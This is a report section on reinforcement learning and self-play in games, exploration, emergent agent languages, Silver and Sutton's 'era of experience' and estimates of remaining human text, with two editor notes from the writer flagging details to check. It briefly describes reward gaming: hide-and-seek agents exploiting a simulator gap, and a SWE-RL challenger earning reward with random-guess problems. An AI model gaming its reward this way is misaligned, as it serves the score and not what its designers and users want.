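All these agents practised in an exact and usually very fast copy of the world they would later perform in. Ataraxos played 163 million games, which would have taken more than 18,000 years at one hour per game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors, using their own simulator, which can produce over 40 million frames a second on a single processor. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

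Besides saving time, a simulator lets the agent lose millions of games without hurting anyone, return to an earlier position and try something else, and, in Stratego, check its guesses about hidden pieces. A medical agent can't give the same patient two different treatments and compare the results, and it may have to wait years to find out whether one worked.

The reward was also unambiguous. In chess, for example, the rules determine who won, so an agent can earn the reward for winning only by winning. Even so, the box riders in hide-and-seek exploited a small difference between the simulator and what its designers intended. In most other settings, the reward only approximates what people want, and an agent that searches as thoroughly as AlphaZero is likely to find cases where the two differ.

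The third condition is an opponent that improves along with the learner. A chess beginner who played only Stockfish would lose every game and learn little from the results. In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the results stay informative. And in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can improve its results only by playing better or by finding a weakness in the learner's play.

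This is harder to arrange outside such games. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a setup in which one agent, the challenger, invents programming problems for another to solve. The challenger gets more reward the less often the solver succeeds, but is penalised if the solver never does. With eight attempts per problem, a solver with a 5% chance on each would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, so the challenger should aim for a success rate somewhat above 5%. A clever challenger can hit that target without teaching the solver anything useful, for example by making success depend on guessing a random number. It would then keep earning reward after the solver had stopped improving.

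Where all three conditions hold, the record in games is strong evidence that learning from a very simple reward can produce superhuman behaviour, often without human examples. It is reasonable to expect similar results in other areas where results can be checked exactly and practice takes few resources, such as formal mathematics, where a computer can verify each proof. Sokota and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to strategic problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately.

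The successes in games are much weaker evidence about the rest of the world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. Real-world experience might make up for this because it is far more varied than self-play. But KataGo had exact rules, a perfect reward and millions of practice games, and it still failed to learn something about Go that an amateur can pick up in minutes.

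---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S18, the copy of the 2021 paper, because I still haven't seen a decision on the access block I mentioned after sections 2, 3 and 4. The section therefore leaves out that paper's discussion of AlphaZero. I wrote these details from memory and they need checking: the account of MuZero, the methods of the two chess concept studies (including Kramnik's finding and the lack of a comparison group), and the rewards, round counts and transfer results for hide-and-seek.

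## Where did game-playing agents need more than a reward?

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and the result of each game. Researchers who tried similar methods on video games, team games and games of negotiation often had to add help such as a bonus for exploring, recordings of human play, or practice with a model of a human partner. Some of this help replaced knowledge that a better algorithm could have learned from the game, and the rest supplied facts about people that the game doesn't contain.

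### A key that random play almost never reaches

In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned Atari video games from the screen and the score. It got more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. But it got 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, even after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

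The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. An Atari controller allows 18 actions. If only one sequence of 100 actions led to the key, random play would find it about once in $18^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{125}$ attempts.

The key is easier to reach in the real game, because many sequences work. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of passing each obstacle. If random play passed each of five obstacles one time in ten, it would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. With ten such obstacles, it would take ten billion attempts. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate at about one reward in half a million steps, or roughly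 nine hours of play at 15 actions a second.

At that rate, an agent that played randomly for as long as DQN trained would have reached the key about 100 times. But DQN soon started choosing nine out of ten actions by its own estimates, which couldn't guide it towards the key before it had found any reward.

Salimans and Chen got around this with one recording of a person playing the game. They started the agent just in front of the key, where a single jump earned the reward. Each time the agent succeeded often enough, they moved its starting point slightly earlier in the recording, until it was starting from the beginning of the game. If a task needs $N$ correct actions in a row, this reduces the practice required from roughly $2^N$ steps to roughly $N^2$, or from $10^{15}$ to 2,500 for the fifty-square corridor. The agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording.

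Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), does not need the recording. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, takes random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats similar images as the same situation. In the fifty-square corridor, an agent that always returned to the furthest square it had reached would need about two tries per square, or about 100 in total.

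Go-Explore usually returns to a situation by restoring a saved game state. The action sequences it finds this way may fail if anything varies. A second phase therefore trains a network with a version of Salimans and Chen's method, using Go-Explore's best sequences in place of the human recording.

| Game | Best earlier result | Average human | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
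| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

With the hints, the program compared situations by the character's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys. This small amount of human knowledge raised the score on that game about fortyfold, past the human world record of 1.2 million.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) doesn't need saved states. The agent receives the game's reward plus a second reward for novelty, which is high when a situation is unlike both those earlier in the same game and those in past games. It learns 32 policies, which differ in how much they discount later rewards and in how much weight they give novelty, from a lot to none. A separate controller learns which policy currently scores highest and uses it more often.

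A novelty reward can also make learning harder. In one test, an agent had to find a coin in an empty room, and touching the coin ended the round. Going straight to the coin was best for the score, but avoiding it and visiting every other square was best for novelty. A single network struggled to learn both policies when the novelty reward was large, so Agent57 estimates the two returns with separate networks. Byrnes's songbird similarly has two reward signals that train different parts of its brain.

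Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari collection. MuZero had a higher average score but did no better than random play on Venture. The benchmark is below the best human scores. Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that Agent57's tests were easier than their own because the games were mostly deterministic. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the benchmark on Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run.

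Two years later, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) passed the benchmark on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Within seven years of DQN's score of zero, better algorithms had solved the problem and then learned to solve it with far less play.

Montezuma's Revenge is arguably not a counterexample to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because the score always specified what the agent should achieve, and exploration belongs to what Sutton calls the solution rather than the problem. But the game does weaken the conjecture that trial and error will find good behaviour without much help. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Neither a standard reinforcement learning algorithm nor one with a novelty bonus found a single reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions quickly, but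 it relied on saved states and on hints from the researchers about what to track.

### StarCraft without human replays

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top human league and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

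AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in a public collection of human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then played against a league of other agents for 44 days. Some of those agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which reduced the tendency of ordinary self-play to cycle through the same strategies.

The human games still influenced training during this second stage. AlphaStar was penalized when its action probabilities departed from those of the imitating network. In some games it also received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings.

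Vinyals and colleagues measured how much this helped in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three races. They used Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for every loss:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
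| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, an opponent that never acts is rated 0, and the game's easiest built-in program is rated 418. Taken literally, a rating of 149 means that the agent trained without human games would score only about 70% against the opponent that never acts.

Reinforcement learning that started from imitation raised the rating by only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it by another 380. An agent can apparently lose the human strategies it starts with if nothing keeps it close to them.

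Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but building aircraft and using them badly is worse than continuing with ground units. To discover their value by chance, the agent would have to build and control them well over thousands of steps, and nearly every small change in that direction lowers its chance of winning.

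AlphaStar learned to imitate because DeepMind gave it a separate imitation objective and a set of replays, not because imitating helped it win. Defenders could argue that imitation is one of the abilities reward maximisation should produce, since watching good players is an efficient way to improve, but AlphaStar isn't an example of that.

A better reply is that the human games only saved time. StarCraft's rules determine whether aircraft are worth building, so an agent could in principle learn this without human games. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because each agent had limited practice. Ataraxos has since beaten the best Stratego players without learning from human games, although a Stratego player moves only one piece per turn.

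The building game Minecraft is another encouraging case. In 2022, OpenAI's agent VPT learned to make diamond tools, which takes people thousands of actions, but it had first learned from about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. A year later, Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 collected diamonds without any human recordings, by learning a world model and practising inside it. Its designers still helped by rewarding it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe.

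### Rewards that people wrote by hand

OpenAI relied on intermediate rewards to train OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the aim was to win, but that extra rewards were important for successful training.

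A win was worth 5 to each player on the team. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, and the towers were worth between 2.25 and 4.5. A player lost 1 for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. Developers who knew the game chose these numbers, which needed only minor changes later.

The designers subtracted 0.6 from a player's reward for killing an enemy, because the kill also brought gold and experience, each with its own reward, and the total would otherwise have been too high. They also scaled down the extra rewards as the game went on, because players become more powerful and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. Each player learned mainly from its own rewards at first, and the designers later increased the share that came from the team's average.

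The discount shows how much work these extra rewards did. In OpenAI's baseline experiments, the discount factor was 0.9993 per step, and a 45-minute game has about 20,000 steps. At the start of such a game, the reward for eventually winning therefore counted for

$$5 \times 0.9993^{20{,}000} \approx 0.000004$$

In the first minutes of a game, one unit of gold earned immediately counted for more than a thousand times as much as the eventual win, so the agent was in effect learning to do what its designers believed would lead to a win. OpenAI later found that already skilled agents improved when they discounted distant rewards less.

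Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the final result. They raised the discount factor to 0.99996, so that a win 45 minutes away kept about 45% of its value. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. Its skill rating reached 155, compared with about 100 for that program and 254 for the version that beat OG. It learned much more slowly than with the extra rewards and played the start of the game less well, perhaps because early moves are the least clearly connected to the result.

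This is the best evidence for the defenders' likely reply, that the extra rewards only made it easier to work out which actions had mattered. The agent could learn a fair amount about Dota from the final result of each game alone. The experiment was too small to show whether it could have learned enough this way to beat the champions.

Even with the extra rewards, OpenAI Five needed about 45,000 years of play over ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). The company repeatedly changed the program and the game during this time. When it trained a new agent from scratch on the final version, training took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one.

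The match with OG also used a restricted form of Dota, with 17 of the game's 117 characters and without some items. Hand-written rules handled the program's purchases. In a four-day public trial, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

In StarCraft and Dota, as in Montezuma's Revenge, agents lacked knowledge about the game. An agent can learn from a simulator whether aircraft beat ground units or whether an early tower is worth defending, if it tries the right things often enough. Progress on Atari suggests that algorithms will need less human help to learn such things, although nobody has yet shown this at the highest level of StarCraft or Dota. But when an agent has to work with people, a simulator may not contain the knowledge the agent needs.

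### Good partners for themselves

OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, yet it could play on a team with people. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported by their AI teammates. This seemed to suggest that self-play could also produce cooperation.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) doubted that agents trained by self-play would, in general, cooperate well with people. They argued that a mixed team in Dota may win simply because the program is good at fighting. They used two small games to show how competition differs from cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to choose the best joint plan, which would earn both of them 8, but they get only 1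 if the partner makes a mistake.

An agent can fail with a new partner even when the partner makes no mistake. When one agent has to signal the lamp's colour to another in the lamp corridor, a beep for red and a buzz for green earn exactly as much reward as the reverse. If an agent that learned the first code meets a partner that learned the second, the partner picks the wrong exit every time and would do better to ignore the signals and guess.

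An agent practising with copies of itself will settle on one of the codes by chance, and more practice won't help it learn which code a stranger uses. Similarly, agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues note that no person would immediately understand this convention.

The experiments used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They earn a reward of 20 every time they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in others neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

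The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in two. They used one half to train a network to imitate people, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitator as its partner. They used the other half to train a second imitator for testing.

Agents trained by self-play did extremely well when paired with themselves. They did much worse with the test imitator, and struggled to match even the simple imitation agent. The agent that practised with a model of people did substantially better. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people, and in some kitchens the difference was small.

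Researchers have since made much better partners without training them on human games. One approach trains an agent with many different partners so that it learns to adapt. The method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to follow different conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, people who played with an agent trained with these partners scored higher on average than people who played with a human expert. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens and, in a study with 73 participants, reported better coordination than earlier methods.

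These results show that an agent doesn't always need human recordings before it meets people. In the corridor, an agent that had practised with both codes could guess in the first round and work out its partner's code from the result. Self-play has enabled it to learn a code quickly, but it still has to learn from the partner which code they use.

Training an agent with practice partners works only if they include someone like the person it eventually meets. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many more moves to make. Agents that train for the score learn to make only onion soup, so a population of them contains no partner who prefers tomatoes. When a person starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with that population spoils it. The designers can add partners with a variety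 of preferences, but this relies on their own knowledge of what people might want.

### Seven players in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for territory and all move at the same time, so they have to predict who will support or attack whom. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders on a turn. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other.

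*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games or extra rewards. To search the many possible orders, DORA took promising sets of orders, changed the orders for a few neighbouring units, and kept changes that did better against the other players' likely moves. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with France against Austria.

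The results were different in the seven-player version, where Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against agents that had learned from human games. One of these human-style agents did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did poorly against six human-style agents.

Self-play tends towards a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result, whatever the opponent does. With seven players, there can be several equilibria, and a strategy from one of them may fail among players who follow another. Similarly, driving on the left works in Britain, where everyone else does it, but is dangerous in France, where people drive on the right.

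A better algorithm for finding equilibria wouldn't solve this, because DORA may already have found a good one. It needed to know which one people play. The successor in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) started from a policy that imitated people, and stayed partly tied to it throughout training. The idea is to maximise the expected result minus a penalty for departing from human play. If people choose action $a$ with probability $\tau(a)$ and its expected value is $u(a)$, the best policy is

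$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people attack 90% of the time and retreat 10% of the time, but retreating is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent retreats 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it retreats more than 99.9% of the time. Training used a range of values, so the agent considered both human-like moves and stronger ones.

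In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two agents of this type had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. They were therefore much better than the average human while still playing in a way that worked with human players.

Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages between turns. Cicero combined a planning method like the one above with a language model. Meta had pretrained the model on internet text and then trained it on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

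Cicero cooperates impressively with people, but it is hardly an example of reward producing language, because its language came from human text. Its planner also used human games to predict what other players would do. A 2024 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won more through strategy than through persuasion.

The defenders' strongest reply is that an agent that practises only with copies of itself is practising in the wrong environment. "Reward is enough" treats other people as part of the environment, and an agent would have to learn their conventions to maximise reward among them. This reply is correct, so neither DORA nor the Overcooked agents refute the hypothesis's claim about what maximising reward would require.

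Training with people gives up much of what made self-play attractive. People can't play at thousands of times normal speed, and they won't put up with a partner that plays badly for the first few thousand games. Matching OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice would take 1,000 people 45 years of playing day and night. Agents that practise with people will therefore need to learn from far less experience, or start with recordings of what people do.

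### Languages that only the agents speak

Language is also a set of conventions, so it raises the same problem in a more complicated form. In many experiments, agents start with meaningless symbols and earn a reward if one can use them to tell another something useful. In a typical game, the speaker sees an object and the listener has to pick it out from several others.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) put agents in a simulated space with coloured landmarks. An agent might know where another should go, but could communicate this only by emitting symbols. Without seeing any human language, the agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and each other, and combined them into short instructions. This supports the claim that a need to coordinate can produce communication with some structure.

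However, the reward for coordination didn't do this alone. The researchers also rewarded the agents for reusing symbols they had already used often, which kept the vocabulary small.

A simple calculation shows why agents might need more than a reward. Suppose 64 objects differ in shape, colour and size, with four possibilities for each. Agents could give every object its own word, which takes 64 words. Or they could have a word for each shape, colour and size and combine three of them to describe an object, which takes only 12. Both codes identify every object correctly and so earn the same reward, but only the second lets a speaker describe a combination that neither agent has seen before.

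In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues found that agents with enough symbols often chose something like the 64-word code. The agents earned nearly the maximum reward, but their codes were hard to interpret and didn't combine words the way human languages do. More structured codes appeared only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed one agent's memory.

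These codes can lack other properties of human language. For example, people tend to use short words for common things because speaking takes effort. In a 2019 study, Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents used longer messages for common things, since they weren't penalized for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, the messages for common things became shorter.

Defenders can reasonably reply that these agents operate in very simple worlds, with a few objects, one task and no need to save effort. In a richer environment, with new situations every day and a penalty for talking, a structured language might earn more reward than a list of codes. The study of message length supports this on a small scale, because a more realistic reward produced a more realistic code. But researchers don't yet know what a sufficiently rich environment would look like. *Learning from Teaching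 Regularization* (2024) notes that there is still no strong research on which general conditions are necessary or sufficient for agents to develop languages that combine words systematically.

The invented codes also have a much narrower range than human language. Agents mostly use them to describe objects or give simple instructions that the task requires. They don't tell stories, discuss what might have happened, explain what a word means or negotiate over new rules, all of which people do routinely.

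Even a much richer invented language wouldn't be English. English speakers call a dog a "dog", but any other sound would work as well if everybody used it. A community of agents could talk about philosophy among themselves and still not understand a child asking for water. To learn what the child means, they would have to hear people speak, in recordings or in person.

An agent can also lose a human language it already has. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela took two agents that had learned from human translations, one to translate French into English and the other to translate that English into German. They then rewarded the agents for the quality of the German. The German improved, but the English drifted from ordinary English because it only had to be useful to the second agent. To limit the drift, the researchers added training signals that tied the English to human sentences and to pictures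 of what the sentences described. DeepMind had similarly found that AlphaStar needed the penalty for departing from human play to keep what it had learned from people.

---

This note is for the editor, not part of the section. I did not use S18, the copy of the 2021 paper, because I still haven't seen a decision on the access block I mentioned after earlier sections. The defenders' replies therefore rely on what the report had already said and on my own reasoning. These details are from memory and need checking: DQN's results on 49 games and its share of random actions, the 390 million frames, VPT and DreamerV3, the results of the 2022 no-press tournament, Cicero and the 2024 study of it, the details of the 2017 landmark experiment, and the studies by Kottur, Chaabouni and Lee and their colleagues.

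## Why do Silver and Sutton expect AI to learn mainly from its own experience?

Human games gave AlphaStar its openings, and human text gave Cicero its language. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they expect human data to become a minor source of progress before long. Their 2025 essay is closer to a manifesto than a proof. Still, it contains an argument with four premises:

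1. Developers have already used most of the human data that can still improve a strong AI system, or soon will.
2. Progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing.
3. Imitation can't produce what nobody knows yet, such as a new theorem or technology.
4. Further progress needs data that improves as the agent improves, and an agent gets such data by interacting with its environment.

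They conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data".

The argument doesn't depend on a shortage of text. If imitation can't take AI beyond what people know, AI needs another source of data however much text there is, and a shortage only makes that need more urgent.

Silver and Sutton argue that agents will quickly outgrow the data from any fixed procedure, including having a model write more training data. For example, a pass or fail on a problem carries one bit of information if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds 99% of the time. An agent therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it improves. Self-play avoids this because the opponent gets harder to beat as the agent gets better.

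### The bitter lesson

Six years earlier, Sutton (2019) had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they had a fixed amount of it, which makes human knowledge look like almost the only way to improve performance.

Sutton describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and satisfies them, but progress later levels off. The breakthrough then comes from people who instead put more computation into search and learning.

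Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

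Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" criticises reliance on knowledge that researchers put in by hand. Language models also draw on human knowledge, through the text they are trained on, but they are a general method that improved enormously with computation. Sutton counted speech recognisers trained on "huge training sets" among the successes, and those sets consist of human speech. Extending his lesson to language models requires the further claim that progress from human data will level off, as progress from hand-built knowledge did. The history of chess and speech recognition gives some reason to suspect this but can't establish it.

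### A fitness assistant with all four features

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. Their example of a health and fitness assistant, with a few added details, illustrates all four.

A fitness assistant would learn from one long stream of experience, whereas a typical chatbot carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. It would follow the same person for months or years, using a watch that records sleep and activity, and might learn that this user abandons any plan that involves early mornings. It could also pursue a long-term goal, so it might recommend hard training that leaves the user tired this week but fitter next year.

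Besides talking to the user, the assistant would take actions such as running code, adding a session to a calendar or lowering the bedroom thermostat. Silver and Sutton compare this with animals, which communicate using the same muscles and senses they use for everything else. Acting also produces evidence. If the assistant changes the temperature on some nights and not others, it can find out whether this user sleeps longer in a cool room.

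The assistant's reward would be grounded in measurements such as heart rate, sleep and activity. Suppose a trainer gives a high rating to a plan with five hard runs a week. A month later, the user's resting heart rate has gone up and they are sleeping an hour less. The grounded reward has fallen, but the trainer's rating is still high because it was given in advance. The assistant could also discover that short walks after dinner work better for this person than anything the trainer would have approved.

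Finally, it would plan with a world model and wouldn't have to reason in human terms. Silver and Sutton imagine the assistant choosing whether to recommend a gym or a health podcast. Suppose each beat per minute off the user's resting heart rate is worth 1. The model predicts a 20% chance that the user will join the gym, which would lower the rate by 5, and a 60% chance that they will listen to the podcast, which would lower it by 2. Recommending the gym is worth $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ and recommending the podcast is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, so the assistant recommends the podcast. If the user keeps ignoring podcasts and the model's estimate drops to 30%, the podcast's value falls to 0.6 and the assistant recommends the gym instead.

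These calculations don't have to be in words. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find more efficient ones by learning how to think. They also argue from history that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. This is a good argument for testing inherited beliefs against the world, but a much weaker one for non-human reasoning, because people made all of those changes while thinking in human languages and mathematics.

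### Simulation, human data, experience

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three eras and sketch them on a chart showing how much of the field's effort and computation goes into reinforcement learning.

In the era of simulation, agents practised in simulators with a clear reward. They matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker, many Atari games and the racing game *Gran Turismo*. AlphaZero kept improving with a larger network, more practice and more time to compute each move. But such agents never moved beyond closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Nobody had a simulator or a score for the things people ask of a chatbot, such as a poem, a diagnosis or a summary of a contract.

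Human text contains examples of a wide range of tasks. In the era of human data, most researchers therefore moved from reinforcement learning agents to language models, which were far more general. Silver and Sutton think the field gave up a valuable ability in this move, because the earlier agents could discover knowledge for themselves. The era of experience is meant to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. Silver and Sutton cite three signs that it is about to begin: the theorem prover AlphaProof, DeepSeek-R1, and prototype agents that operate a computer through the same interface as a person.

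Silver and Sutton list StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the successes of self-play, but the StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, started from human games, and the Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, relied on rewards that its designers wrote. Their list also includes DeepMind's work on cooling Google's data centres, so working in the real world doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to reinforcement learning by itself. The energy bill gives a clear measure of success at cooling, while there is no such measure for a request to write a good poem.

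### What changed after 2021

The 2025 essay repeats the reward-is-enough hypothesis in passing, but it no longer proposes building a useful general system with one fixed reward. Users want different things, so the reward would depend on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results.

This is less of a break with the earlier theory than it sounds, because the agent still receives a single number as its reward at any given moment. Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one can treat the user's feedback as the overall reward and the adjustable reward as a way to maximise it.

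Silver and Sutton write that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and its experience includes people. The difference is whether the agent learns from what happens after it acts. A user's complaint that the assistant's exercise plan left them exhausted is therefore experience, whereas a transcript of strangers discussing exercise is human data.

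That makes the forecast more plausible but harder to check. A company that trains its chatbot on users' reactions could claim to be in the era of experience already. Silver and Sutton also don't specify whether experience would have to account for most of the data, the computation or the gains in ability.

### How much human text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They put the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that language models would fully use it between 2026 and 2032. It is therefore reasonable to expect the text to run out soon, but also reasonable to expect that to take five years.

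The date depends heavily on how developers train their models. For a given amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Epoch AI calculated that, at this ratio, the stock would be enough for a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly $10^{27}$ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a fiftieth of that limit.

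However, developers usually train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. Meta used roughly 200 tokens per parameter for Llama 3-70B. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the ratio for leading models at up to 100 times the usual 20. Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token, we can estimate how much text a run of $10^{27}$ operations would need:

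| Tokens per parameter | Text needed | Share of the 300 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 58 trillion tokens | 19% |
| 200 | 183 trillion tokens | 61% |
| 2,000 | 577 trillion tokens | 192% |

These figures are rough, and too high if some of the computation went into reinforcement learning. But they show that the same model could be far from the limit or well past it, depending on a ratio that companies rarely publish.

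Forecasts of this kind also have a mixed record. In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that models would use up high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but the gains shrink quickly after that.

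Better training methods could extend the supply of text further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a recipe that matched the best result of standard training with about a fifth of the data. The experiment used only 200 million tokens, so the recipe may not work as well for large models. The computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, which doubles the amount of text needed under the 20-token rule, while the stock of web text grows by only 3%. At those rates, even a fivefold saving would last only about two and a half years.

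Private data is another possible source. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes the idea of "peak data", a phrase used by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, arguing that nearly all models have learned from the public web. Epoch AI doubts that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because doing so raises legal problems and competing companies control the messages.

It is less clear how far synthetic data can help. In 2024, Epoch AI thought it reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining. Patel and Han point out that the leading labs use it widely, but didn't test whether it can expand a body of text without making the model worse.

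The answer matters because better data has contributed so much to AI's progress. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. But part of the improvement in data came from choosing text more carefully, which developers can keep doing for a while after the supply stops growing. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models.

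### Have the gains from pretraining slowed?

When Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing", there was some evidence for it. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* describes reports of disappointing results from Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. Anonymous employees said pretraining it on synthetic data had made it too similar to earlier models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic denied that progress was levelling off.

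OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. A shortage of text is only one possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* says competition and limited time led OpenAI to put as much further training as it could into a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to limited computing capacity and to reasoning training, which for a time offered similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

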